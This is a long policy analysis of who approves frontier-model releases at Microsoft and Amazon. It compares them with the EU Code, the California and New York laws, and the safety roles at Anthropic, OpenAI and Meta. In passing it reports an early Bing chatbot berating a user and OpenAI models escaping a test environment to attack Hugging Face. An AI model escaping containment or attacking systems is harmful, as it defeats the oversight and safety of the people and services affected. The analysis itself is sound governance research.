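| Test the model | Nova Responsible AI team and security staff, with Nemesys and METR | The same | Development teams identified the main risks; testers not named |
| Recommend what to do | Nova Responsible AI team concludes that it is safe to release | The same | None named |
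| Approve the release | None named | None named | None named |
| Check afterwards | None named, though METR advised regular retesting | None named, though Amazon added monitoring | None named |

Amazon is much clearer about testing. Its existing responsible-AI staff do the frontier work. The Nova 2 Lite paper lists Claire O'Brien Rajkumar as an author, and her team also writes the rules for ordinary products such as image generators. The same people test a model and declare it safe to release, so in practice one team does two of the five jobs.

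The approval row is blank for every model, but the blanks mean different things. Someone at Amazon certainly approved Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite, because both went on sale, and Amazon has not disclosed who. Senior leadership probably never received a formal threshold report on either model, and the framework did not require one, though they may have seen the results anyway. Someone at Microsoft approved the preview of MAI-Thinking-1, but whether an Executive Officer was involved depends on a rating that may not exist.

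Amazon could add one sentence to each evaluation giving the approver's job title and stating whether senior leadership saw the results. The Nova 2 Lite paper already names eight employees who evaluated the model, but it doesn't identify any of them as the person who approved it.

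## OpenAI, Anthropic and other outside models hosted by Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon sell more than MAI-Thinking-1, Ergo and the Nova models. Microsoft's Azure cloud also offers OpenAI's GPT models, and Amazon's Bedrock service offers Anthropic's Claude. These outside models are often more capable than the cloud companies' own. DeSantis conceded, for example, that Ergo trailed the latest closed models. If someone gets dangerous help through Azure or Bedrock, it could easily come from an outside model.

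### Which outside models the frameworks cover

Amazon's framework applies to "frontier models developed by Amazon". That leaves out Claude and every other hosted model, however dangerous.

Microsoft's framework is a little wider, because it covers an outside model once Microsoft has fine-tuned it with enough computing power. It is less clear whether the framework covers outside models that Microsoft sells unchanged. The first screen applies to "any model" within the scope of the frontier-model laws, which would almost certainly include a new GPT model. But those laws put most of their duties on the developer, and an appendix twice describes the framework as governing "first party" development, meaning Microsoft's own. Microsoft can therefore probably sell a new GPT model without screening it under the framework. The model would instead fall under the general responsible-AI programme, which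 covers every model Microsoft deploys.

| What the company does with an outside model | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Sells it unchanged | General responsible-AI programme | Outside the frontier framework |
| Builds it into its own product | General programme, plus a Sensitive Uses review if the use qualifies | Outside the frontier framework, though Amazon's rules for product teams apply |
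| Fine-tunes it heavily | Frontier framework, above the computing limit | Depends on whether Amazon counts the result as "developed by Amazon" |

There is a good argument for leaving hosted models out of Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic have their own frontier frameworks and know how they trained their models. If every cloud company repeated the weapons tests, the few qualified biologists would spend their time examining the same model several times.

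The argument is weaker for a developer with no framework or a poor one. It also covers only the testing. The host decides which customers get the model and with what filters, and it can close an abuser's account. Someone at Microsoft or Amazon therefore still has to decide on release, even when the developer's tests were excellent.

### What Microsoft checks before a model reaches Azure

Microsoft (2023) described two reviews of an OpenAI model in its reply to questions from the UK government. A joint Microsoft-OpenAI board reviewed the model first. Microsoft then reviewed it inside a finished product, where its engineers could add safeguards and measure their effect.

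The second review seems to have become part of the general programme. In its 2025 transparency report, Microsoft says that its reviews and red teaming in 2024 covered "every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service". Responsible-AI experts from across the company gave product teams recommendations and requirements before release. "Flagship" presumably means the main releases, such as GPT-4o, and not every cheaper or specialised version. By 2026 Microsoft's experts were reviewing anything that involved generative AI, which seems to include new hosted models from any developer.

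The fullest public example of Microsoft testing an outside model is Copilot Voice, which let people talk to the Copilot assistant using GPT-4o's audio abilities. The Sensitive Uses team had red teams from inside and outside the company attack both GPT-4o itself and the finished application, with and without extra safeguards. One worry was that the system could copy a real person's voice, so the product team added a check that blocks any speech too different from the voices on offer.

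This was thorough, and the reviewers tested with the safeguards off, which Amazon's staff failed to do in their cyber tests of Nova Premier. But they were examining a Microsoft product. A customer who builds a different voice application on GPT-4o does not get Copilot's check unless Microsoft also builds it into Azure. Microsoft's list of risks for Copilot Voice covers voices, jailbreaks and copyright-type problems, not weapons.

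Microsoft relies more on conditions of access for customers who use hosted models directly. It filters questions and answers on the Azure OpenAI Service, and in 2023 it filtered Meta's Llama 2 by default. Customers need Microsoft's approval to fully control the OpenAI filters, and their contracts forbid harmful uses.

Microsoft has enforced these conditions in court at least once. A criminal group used leaked customer credentials to get into generative AI services, altered what the services could do, and resold access with instructions for making harmful content. Microsoft cut off the group's access, sued, and seized a website under a court order. It was well placed to notice the break-in because the group used its customers' accounts.

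### Whether the programme can refuse a hosted model

A reviewer's "requirement" should be enough to delay a model, and the Office of Responsible AI can rule out whole categories of use. Cases in which Microsoft held back an outside model are harder to find.

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is one candidate for hosting on Azure. Microsoft usually added OpenAI's models to Azure soon after their launch, but in July 2025 Grok 4 had no confirmed date there, according to TechStory. The Grok chatbot had made pro-Hitler statements on X days before xAI introduced Grok 4, and Microsoft's security teams spent the month trying to make the new model misbehave. TechStory was relaying other outlets' reporting, so the details are uncertain.

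If the account is right, Microsoft can delay a hosted model when it wants to, but this doesn't show that the Office of Responsible AI can insist on a delay against the wishes of the people selling the model. The scandal was also much of the reason for the delay. Pro-Hitler posts embarrass a company immediately, whereas a model with dangerous knowledge of pathogens might embarrass nobody until someone used that knowledge.

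Refusing to host an OpenAI model would also cost Microsoft more. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* (2026) reported that after OpenAI restructured, Microsoft owned 27 per cent of it. A refusal would hurt Azure's sales and Microsoft's investment, and customers could still buy the model directly from OpenAI.

### Bedrock

Amazon has a similar conflict because it is a major investor in Anthropic. By early February 2026, it was also discussing an investment in OpenAI.

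Two general rules could give Amazon's staff power over a hosted model: the cloud business's 2023 rule on fixing security risks before a launch, and the central security team's review of AI projects. Adding a new Claude model to Bedrock might well count as a product launch or an AI project, but Amazon could instead treat Bedrock as the product, review it once, and add models without another review.

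The security team may review each model, but its main job is to check that nobody can break into the service. Claude could pass that review and still be capable of teaching someone to attack a power station. Amazon's responsible-AI teams ask the more relevant questions, about harmful output, but their rules are for employees who build AI products, and Anthropic, not Amazon, builds Claude.

The frontier framework would require Amazon to tell its Chief Security Officer if a Nova model crossed the cyber threshold, but not if a Claude model with the same abilities did. Amazon could close this gap with little effort by requiring Anthropic's test results to go to the same three recipients before each Claude launch on Bedrock.

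### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI, which began working together in 2019, once had a joint Deployment Safety Board. They set up its processes in 2021, and Microsoft presented it as a way to review models for safety before release, well before any law required such reviews.

Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its later use in a product. Teams prepared detailed files for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including the results of adversarial tests. They drew on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience. The board also investigated what a model could do. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had been through the process.

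On paper, the board was better than much of what replaced it, because it had a name, a published trigger for review, and members from a company other than the one launching the product. But Microsoft did not publish the board's membership or voting rules, so outsiders could not tell whether one company could overrule the other.

### The test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft was adding a chatbot to its Bing search engine. Months before the public launch, when a user in India named Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, an early version replied that the user was "either delusional or paranoid", Fortune (2023) reported in February.

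By then the chatbot had also unsettled Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist. Kevin Scott, the co-leader of Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft's public test in India had already turned up the same behaviour, though Scott may have been right that lab testing could not have.

More than a year later, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Roose (2024) that Microsoft had started that test without the safety board's approval. He also said the board found out through reports of Bing's odd behaviour and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

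Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied it, saying that the tests in India had used no OpenAI models and that the first GPT-4 release, in early 2023, had gone through "a predecessor" of the board. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statement that the joint process dated from 2021, unless the board changed form in between.

After the article appeared, Microsoft reversed its position. Shaw confirmed that Bing had run a "small flight", a trial on a limited number of users, which included results from an early version of what became GPT-4. He also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it later. He did not confirm that the board had failed to act, although approving a test already under way is not very different.

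The false denial was probably an honest mistake, since Shaw attributed the correction to "more research". If so, even Microsoft's spokesman could not easily find out which model the company had tested on the public 18 months earlier, or who had approved it.

The harm seems to have been small. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the model did not pose a huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She was concerned about the precedent, because she wanted the company to have reliably followed safety processes in place before the technology became more powerful.

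Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified that chief executive Sam Altman had told directors that the safety board had reviewed three variants of ChatGPT when it had reviewed only one, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. McCauley was among the directors who removed Altman in 2023, so she is not a neutral witness. If she is right, two variants missed the board's review while OpenAI's directors believed, because Altman had told them so, that all three had been reviewed.

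### Whether the board still exists

It is unclear whether the joint board still meets. In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) described its oversight of releases as the work of two internal bodies. A Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, and a committee of OpenAI's board of directors oversees major releases. Microsoft's 2026 framework does not mention the joint board, but this is limited evidence that the board has stopped meeting, because the framework is mainly about Microsoft's own models.

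Changes in the partnership have also made a joint board of the two companies less useful. In 2026 OpenAI agreed to make Amazon the exclusive reseller of its enterprise platform for AI agents. A joint board with Microsoft would have no obvious authority over what Amazon sells, even if it still reviewed every model intended for Azure.

If the board no longer exists, OpenAI alone decides whether its models' dangerous capabilities are acceptable, and Microsoft then reviews its own use of the models. Microsoft may think this is a sensible division of labour, but it would have given up a formal say in OpenAI's decision, which is the more serious of the two.

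### How a launch misses its review

Bing's India test is one small case, but it shows that a clear remit isn't enough. The test started without the Deployment Safety Board, so nobody needed to overrule the board. Neither company has explained why the test began that way. The engineers may have thought that a small trial inside an existing search engine was not a release, or that an early version of GPT-4 did not yet count as the model.

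Microsoft is better protected against this now because engineers must register each new AI system while designing it. But its frontier framework still doesn't define what counts as a release. Microsoft lists sharing a model with trusted users "before general availability" among its safeguards, partly to learn how the model performs in use. It does not specify whether the Executive Officers must approve the model before those users get it or only before everyone else does.

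Microsoft and Amazon run the servers for hosted models, so part of the remedy is technical. They could block all customer traffic to a new model, even a trial on one user in a thousand, until the system has a recorded approval. A product team that forgot about the review, or decided that it didn't apply, would then learn that approval was missing before any customer used the model. Amazon's two-person rules already do something similar for code.

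## What the law requires companies to say about responsibility

Microsoft and Amazon wrote their first frameworks voluntarily. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules on what such documents must cover. All three require a company to describe how it organises responsibility for severe risks, but none requires it to tell the public who can refuse a release.

### California's SB 53

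California's *SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Such a company must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, two of which concern who decides. One is reviewing test results and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or to use it extensively inside the company. The other is "instituting internal governance practices" to ensure that staff carry out the framework.

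SB 53 requires companies to describe their practices, but it doesn't require them to name a responsible person or even define a post. A company could comply by describing a committee that has existed for years, and probably also by stating that senior executives review the assessments before each release.

Companies have a reason to be vague about who approves releases, because a company that fails to comply with its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If Microsoft had written that its president approves every release, a release approved by its chief technology officer would be a violation. Because it wrote "Executive Officers (or their delegates)", approval by almost any senior employee complies.

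Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The law sets no minimum number of users, so a small public trial like Bing's in India would probably count today if the model were large enough, though a company might argue that the trial was an evaluation. At or before deployment, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part, but it does not have to say who approved the release.

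The law also requires a large developer to give employees who work on severe risks an anonymous way to report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. The developer must send monthly updates to an employee who files a report and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, leaving out anyone the employee accuses. If the law covers Amazon, a tester there who thought a colleague had wrongly placed a model just below a threshold could use this channel, but the model might be on sale before the next quarterly report.

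An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own safety protocols (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). The legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York came closer to requiring a responsible person. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally required developers to designate senior compliance personnel, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations without enough detail, and in March 2026 she signed a version modelled on California's law. That version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for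 Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers the same ten subjects as California's law and has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Its wording on internal governance is also the same, so an existing body would satisfy it too. But New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, so a one-sentence answer could be riskier there than in California.

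New York requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement must name a point of contact and two backups to receive questions from the government. These people don't need any seniority or power over releases, and the state will leave their contact information out of its published list of companies that have filed.

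A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the state's scheme, and it may write rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could, for example, ask for the job title of whoever approves a release. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California's agency has no comparable general power.

### The EU Code, level by level

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can show they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The code's section on severe risks, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines roles much more specifically than either state law.

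Under Commitment 8, a signatory must define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The Code divides the work into four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and sets out an arrangement that it presumes to be good enough:

| Level | Responsibility | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|
| The board in its supervisory role, or another independent body | Oversight of how the company assesses and reduces risk | A specific committee, such as a risk or audit committee |
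| Executive management | Ownership, which means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run research or products |
| Executive management | Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or products |
| Operational teams | Parts of ownership | Managers of particular research areas or products |
| Internal assurance, where it exists | Telling the board or independent body whether the company's processes are adequate | For example, the head of internal audit |
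| External assurance, where it exists | Backing up the internal check | Outside auditors, as appropriate |

The Code allows the head of product to be responsible for the product's risks, and adds a second executive who has no stake in the product. This is a sensible answer to the problem of a vice president who both runs the model team and judges its safeguards. The people who build a model know it best, so a company that excluded them from managing its risks would probably manage those risks worse.

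But the second executive only supports and monitors, and has no veto under Commitment 8. None of the four responsibilities the commitment lists is the power to approve or refuse a release. The owner of the risk would presumably have that power, but a company could give it to someone else.

A separate part of the Code requires a signatory to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model explaining how it decided to release it, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The signatory must also keep a record of its key risk decisions and show it to the Office on request. It has to publish a summary of its framework and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. EU officials could therefore know how Microsoft or Amazon approved a model when customers do not.

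The Code requires defined functions but doesn't require a company to publish anyone's name. Existing bodies can fill all four functions, and the Code's examples include audit committees, which many large companies already have. The main restriction is on independence, since under the presumed arrangement a company could assign support and monitoring to an existing post, but not to someone who also runs research or products. A company may depart from this arrangement if it defines the responsibilities clearly and in a way that suits its structure.

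Signatories must also give the people in these roles suitable staff, money, information and computing power. They must promote a "healthy risk culture". Signs of one include staff being able to challenge decisions and anonymous surveys finding that staff are comfortable raising concerns.

### Which rules reach Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon both signed the whole Code, unlike xAI, which joined only the safety chapter. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that the two companies were among the first 26 signatories, and the European Commission lists both.

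A signature doesn't show that either company has a model covered by the safety chapter. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models, and many of the other signatories are much smaller than Microsoft or Amazon.

Whether the three sets of rules cover a Microsoft or Amazon model depends mainly on how much computation was used to train it, and the public evidence on that is poor. Microsoft doesn't name any model as covered, and its model card for MAI-Thinking-1 leaves even the training time blank. Amazon's framework has no computing threshold, so its evaluations of the Nova models don't show that any of them crossed a legal one. Coverage could also differ by place, since a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the EU's threshold but well below the other two.

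Selling GPT or Claude models doesn't place these duties on Microsoft or Amazon. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies that only host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York law, and California's definition also depends on training a model.

Heavy fine-tuning is harder to classify. Suppose Microsoft uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations to further train an outside model that originally took 10²⁶. Microsoft's framework would apply, because the extra training is more than a third of the original. California law counts the original training toward the model's total, which would therefore exceed the state's threshold. But the law's definition of a frontier developer also refers to the computing power that the company itself "has used, or intends to use", and Microsoft's share would be less than half the threshold. Microsoft would probably not be covered by the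 California law, though a court could disagree.

Neither company appears to have published a separate document for legal compliance, and METR lists one framework for each. Microsoft seems to want its framework to cover legal compliance too, since it revised the text in February 2026 with all three rules in mind. This is feasible, as METR (2025) has drafted a model framework that combines passages derived from the Code and SB 53.

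Microsoft's text may not cover who decides whether its own engineers can start using a dangerous model. California law requires companies to describe how they review their safeguards before extensive internal use as well as before release. Microsoft's Executive Officers approve "deployment", which may mean only release to customers, as it does in California's law.

Amazon's framework still dates from February 2025, before either state law or the final Code, and has no separate condition for internal use. If Amazon has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, the 2025 text alone would probably not satisfy California's law. If it hasn't, the law doesn't require it to publish a framework. Signatories to the Code must notify the AI Office of their frameworks but need not always publish them, so either company may have given the Office a fuller framework in private.

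### Microsoft and Amazon against the Code

The Code's four responsibilities are a useful test of the published frameworks, even if no model is in scope yet. The result is not a legal finding, because a company could have assigned all four in an internal document.

| Responsibility | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Filled. The framework is subject to board oversight, and a board committee receives updates on responsible AI | Empty. The framework gives the board no role |
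| Ownership | Vague. Unnamed Executive Officers decide on deployment, but no executive has the task of managing the risks before then | Mostly filled. The senior vice president for model development receives threshold reports and probably helps approve safeguards |
| Support and monitoring | Vague. The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework | Vague. The Chief Security Officer receives some results, and a governance programme with no named leader monitors compliance |
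| Assurance | Filled. The framework is subject to independent internal audit | Empty. The framework gives internal audit no role |

Microsoft is stronger on oversight and assurance, though it covers both in half a sentence. It doesn't say how often auditors review the framework or which board committee is responsible for it. The Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee is the obvious candidate.

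Amazon is stronger on risk ownership. Its senior vice president for model development, now Peter DeSantis, closely matches the Code's example of a head of research or product. DeSantis is also responsible for the launch, but the Code allows this if someone independent oversees him.

The Chief Security Officer could be that person, since the job is separate from building models. But monitoring a process requires seeing ordinary results as well as alarming ones, and under Amazon's framework, this officer receives only the results that exceed a threshold.

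Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, seems an even better fit, because overseeing AI governance is already her job. Her rank might be a problem, since the Code calls for a member of the "management body in its executive function" and Crampton was not on Microsoft's 2025 list of executive officers. However, one of the Code's examples is a vice president, so the drafters may have meant to include people below the top tier. The larger problem is that Microsoft's framework gives her authority over the document but no duty to monitor how teams apply it to a model.

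Amazon's entry for assurance is blank, even though it hired METR and Nemesys Insights to examine Nova models, because those firms judged whether particular models were dangerous. Assurance under the Code means checking whether the company's whole process is adequate, including who reports to whom and whether anyone skipped a step. Amazon surely has internal auditors who could do this, and it would only have to add them to the framework.

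### Enforcement

The EU's enforcement powers are the most relevant to internal roles. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from 2 August 2026 the European Commission could request information, seek access to models and order recalls. The Commission said it would focus on whether companies that signed the Code follow it. If either company has a model in scope, officials can ask who holds each of the four responsibilities, and a reply of only "senior leadership" would be hard to defend.

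In California, only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. New York's Attorney General will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Before the RAISE Act was amended, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A company that fails to file New York's required disclosure statement also faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, a negligible amount for Microsoft or Amazon.

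The federal government has taken a lighter approach. The White House accord of September 2026 on internal controls and outside auditors is voluntary, and the six signatories that NDTV Profit reported do not include Microsoft or Amazon.

Both state laws could also be short-lived. An executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California and New York laws prime targets. If those challenges succeeded, only the EU Code would remain of the three rules, and most of what it makes companies write about their decisions goes privately to officials.

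## Existing bodies compared with dedicated safety roles

California, New York and the EU all let a company assign responsibility for frontier risk to existing employees. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each created a role or committee for it, so they are the natural comparison for Microsoft and Amazon.

### Who advises and who decides at other developers

Anthropic comes closest to giving the job to one person. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, requires a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources, handles reports of non-compliance and settles how to interpret the policy.

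Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. Staff experts draft it and colleagues look for weaknesses. The officer and the chief executive then together make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. They send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

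OpenAI relies on a committee of its own staff, the Safety Advisory Group. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. It reads a Capabilities Report on each covered model and determines whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group also reads a Safeguards Report and can recommend release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards inadequate. "OpenAI Leadership" makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees the process.

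Google DeepMind uses review councils. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises the company because outsiders cannot tell which internal body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives. The institute wants Google DeepMind to appoint an executive risk officer.

Meta is a middle case, because it has added one dedicated post to its existing company-wide launch review. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Director of Alignment and Risk runs the risk assessments and reports to the Chief AI Officer. Together they decide each model's risk rating, a job that Microsoft assigns to nobody. Meta is less clear about who approves deployment. In one passage, the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director may approve it, but a few pages later the Chief AI Officer must. Perhaps the Director can demand more safeguards but cannot release a model alone.

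| Developer | Who advises | Who has the final word |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff experts who draft the Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, joined in some cases by the board and the Trust |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | "OpenAI Leadership" |
| Google DeepMind | Review councils | Unclear to outsiders |
| Meta | Research, product and review teams | Chief AI Officer, or possibly the Director of Alignment and Risk |
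| Microsoft | Whoever writes the recommendation | Executive Officers or their delegates |
| Amazon | The testing team | Probably senior leadership |

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, senior executives make or share the final decision. The dedicated safety person or group mostly changes what those executives have to read and whom they have to persuade before they give approval.

### When a rival already sells something similar

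Executives who want to launch a borderline model can nearly always argue that a competitor's model does much the same. For example, if their model gives beginners some help with growing a known virus, they could point out that a rival's model gives similar help. The companies differ in who has to accept this argument before the model can launch.

- At Microsoft, the argument can go into the recommendation, and an Executive Officer or a delegate can accept it.
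- At Amazon, the testers may settle it themselves, because help that people can get from existing tools does not count towards the threshold. Senior leadership might never hear the argument.
- At Anthropic, if the argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report explicitly.
- At OpenAI, the company may adjust its safeguards on these grounds only if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did and judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

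Anthropic's rule is the most useful one for settling who decides. It stops the chief executive and the officer, who see the competition every day, from relying on the easiest argument for release, and requires them to convince people with less stake in the launch. Microsoft and Amazon could copy it without creating a new post, since each already has a board.

### Departures and a reorganisation at OpenAI

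A dedicated role is only useful while somebody holds it. OpenAI's has changed hands and shape several times in under two years.

When OpenAI published its current framework in April 2025, its most senior official for catastrophic risk had just left the post, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. A spokesperson said that Agarwal had by then led the Safety Advisory Group for two months. The new framework described the group's duties in detail but did not name its members. In late December, OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

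A larger change followed in July 2026, weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes both accounts, which agree on more than the headlines suggested. Separate leaders now cover cyber risks, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

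OpenAI moved some way towards the arrangement at Microsoft and Amazon, where existing teams do the frontier risk work. The change may have improved testing, because cyber specialists probably keep up with their field better when they work together. But, as Constantin points out, no single team now oversees all the risks. If a model falls just short of the thresholds for both cyberattacks and self-improvement, the leader for each area could reasonably report no breach, and Jain or the Safety Advisory Group would have to notice that the two results together are worrying.

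The advisory group still exists, but OpenAI now describes its role more loosely. In the April 2025 framework, all of the group's recommendations "will go" to the company's leaders. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, the company's determinations "may be reviewed with" the group. This difference may only reflect that a blog post is less precise than a policy, or it could mean that some decisions no longer pass through the group.

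### Anthropic's officer has another job

Anthropic's dedicated safety role has been more stable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces the promise to appoint an officer from the first version of the policy in 2023 through version 2.2, and the July 2026 version keeps the position.

When Anthropic revised the policy after its first year, it gave the role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, according to the website AI Productivity. Anthropic may have appointed someone else since. If Kaplan still holds the post, the best-known dedicated safety role in the industry belongs to an existing executive with another job, and a chief science officer would normally have a large stake in the models.

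That makes the difference between Anthropic and Microsoft smaller than it first appears. Microsoft could name Brad Smith its frontier risk officer without hiring anyone. Unlike Microsoft, Anthropic has a public list of duties attached to one title, so people would know whom to ask if a dangerous model got out.

### The case that existing bodies make the decision clearer

The first argument for using existing bodies is that Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and Amazon's central security team already impose requirements on product teams, whereas a new safety committee would have to persuade those teams to comply. Microsoft's reviewers, for example, got a radiology tool shipped with its summary feature off by default. By contrast, OpenAI's leaders can launch a model even if the company's advisory group finds its safeguards inadequate.

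The best reply is that frontier decisions require a different kind of authority from authority over a product team. Someone may have to refuse a launch that senior executives want, and the published record contains no case in which either office has done that. Anthropic's officer shares the final determination with the chief executive, which at least gives a safety role a part in the decision. It is still unclear whether an officer appointed by the company would hold out against its chief executive.

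Existing bodies also have staff. At Amazon, the responsible-AI team that writes rules for ordinary products also worked on the large weapons study of Nova 2 Lite. A new office might have needed a year to recruit people who could run that study. OpenAI's experience supports using existing bodies too, since the company reorganised its specialist team in the middle of its worst safety incident. But existing staff are also easy to move, and Amazon cut jobs in its AGI organisation in the same month.

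Reporting channels give existing bodies less of an advantage than they appear to. Microsoft already had an internal audit function and a board committee that receives regular updates, but Anthropic built channels better suited to frontier AI risk. Its staff can report a suspected breach of the policy to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer must reach a member of the board. Outside reviewers check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. Meta is still developing its reporting protocol, under which every complaint will eventually go to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, even a complaint about one of them.

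The strongest argument for using existing bodies is that they are already part of the launch process. Microsoft's engineers register each AI system during design, so reviewers know it exists, whereas a separate committee has to be told. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board was a dedicated body with a clear remit, but Bing's trial in India began without its approval.

A dedicated arrangement can solve this too, but only with a written rule. Under Meta's framework, staff must assess a model before a "controlled deployment", such as a test on a small percentage of users, if it is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than the models Meta has already tried on the public. This is almost exactly the rule the India trial lacked, and Microsoft's framework still has nothing as explicit.

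Finally, using existing bodies is supposed to avoid a second chain of command. If the head of research reports to the chief executive and a safety officer can also stop the research, engineers may get contradictory instructions. Dedicated roles create this problem. Anthropic's policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer, and Meta gives two versions of who approves a model, which could leave a product team with approval from one person and no answer from the other.

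But Microsoft and Amazon have not avoided this problem, since neither has published a rule for what happens when its executives disagree. A second chain of command is also partly the purpose of a dedicated safety role, because a company that wants somebody to be able to say no has to accept that two people will sometimes give different answers. The company can make clear which answer counts with a one-line rule, such as "A model is not released unless both approve."

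### The case that existing bodies blur the decision

The first criticism is that outsiders cannot tell who makes the decisions. This is fair to Microsoft, which refers to multiple Executive Officers without naming them, but only partly fair to Amazon, which lists by title the people who receive a threshold report.

OpenAI has a dedicated committee, but its policy is nearly as vague. Its April 2025 framework gives the final decision to "Leadership", and the main text on decisions doesn't list the leaders or the committee's members. Vagueness therefore comes from how a company writes its policy, whichever structure it picks. Anthropic and Meta show that giving a title is enough to identify who decides, and Microsoft could quickly replace "Executive Officers" with titles.

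Delegation is harder to excuse. Microsoft adds "or their delegates" three times on one page, while Anthropic assigns approval to the chief executive and the officer without that phrase. If Kaplan approved a bad release on poor advice, he would still have approved it, whereas a Microsoft executive who had delegated the decision could say they never made it. Microsoft's defenders could reply that busy executives always rely on their staff, and that admitting it is more honest. Kaplan presumably did not read every test result either, and Anthropic was hiring a head of responsible scaling at the time to coordinate the work. But relying on someone's advice is different from handing them the decision.

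Another complaint is that building on an existing programme creates two rulebooks. Microsoft has a frontier framework and a Responsible AI Standard, and a team may have to work out which one governs its model. Having two rulebooks is also common among companies with dedicated safety roles. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and other regulations, and a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and, since 2026, a separate Frontier Governance Framework that covers its legal duties.

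OpenAI's legal document has three tiers of risk, while its older one has two thresholds, High and Critical. The legal document also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the older one. A model could therefore raise a concern under only one of the documents. OpenAI reduces this problem by using the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations under both.

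Having two documents causes little confusion if the same people decide under both. At Microsoft, different people may decide, because the choice between a medium and a high rating may also determine whether the model goes to the Executive Officers. This is a drawback of Microsoft's arrangement, and it would remain even if the wording of the two documents were fully consistent.

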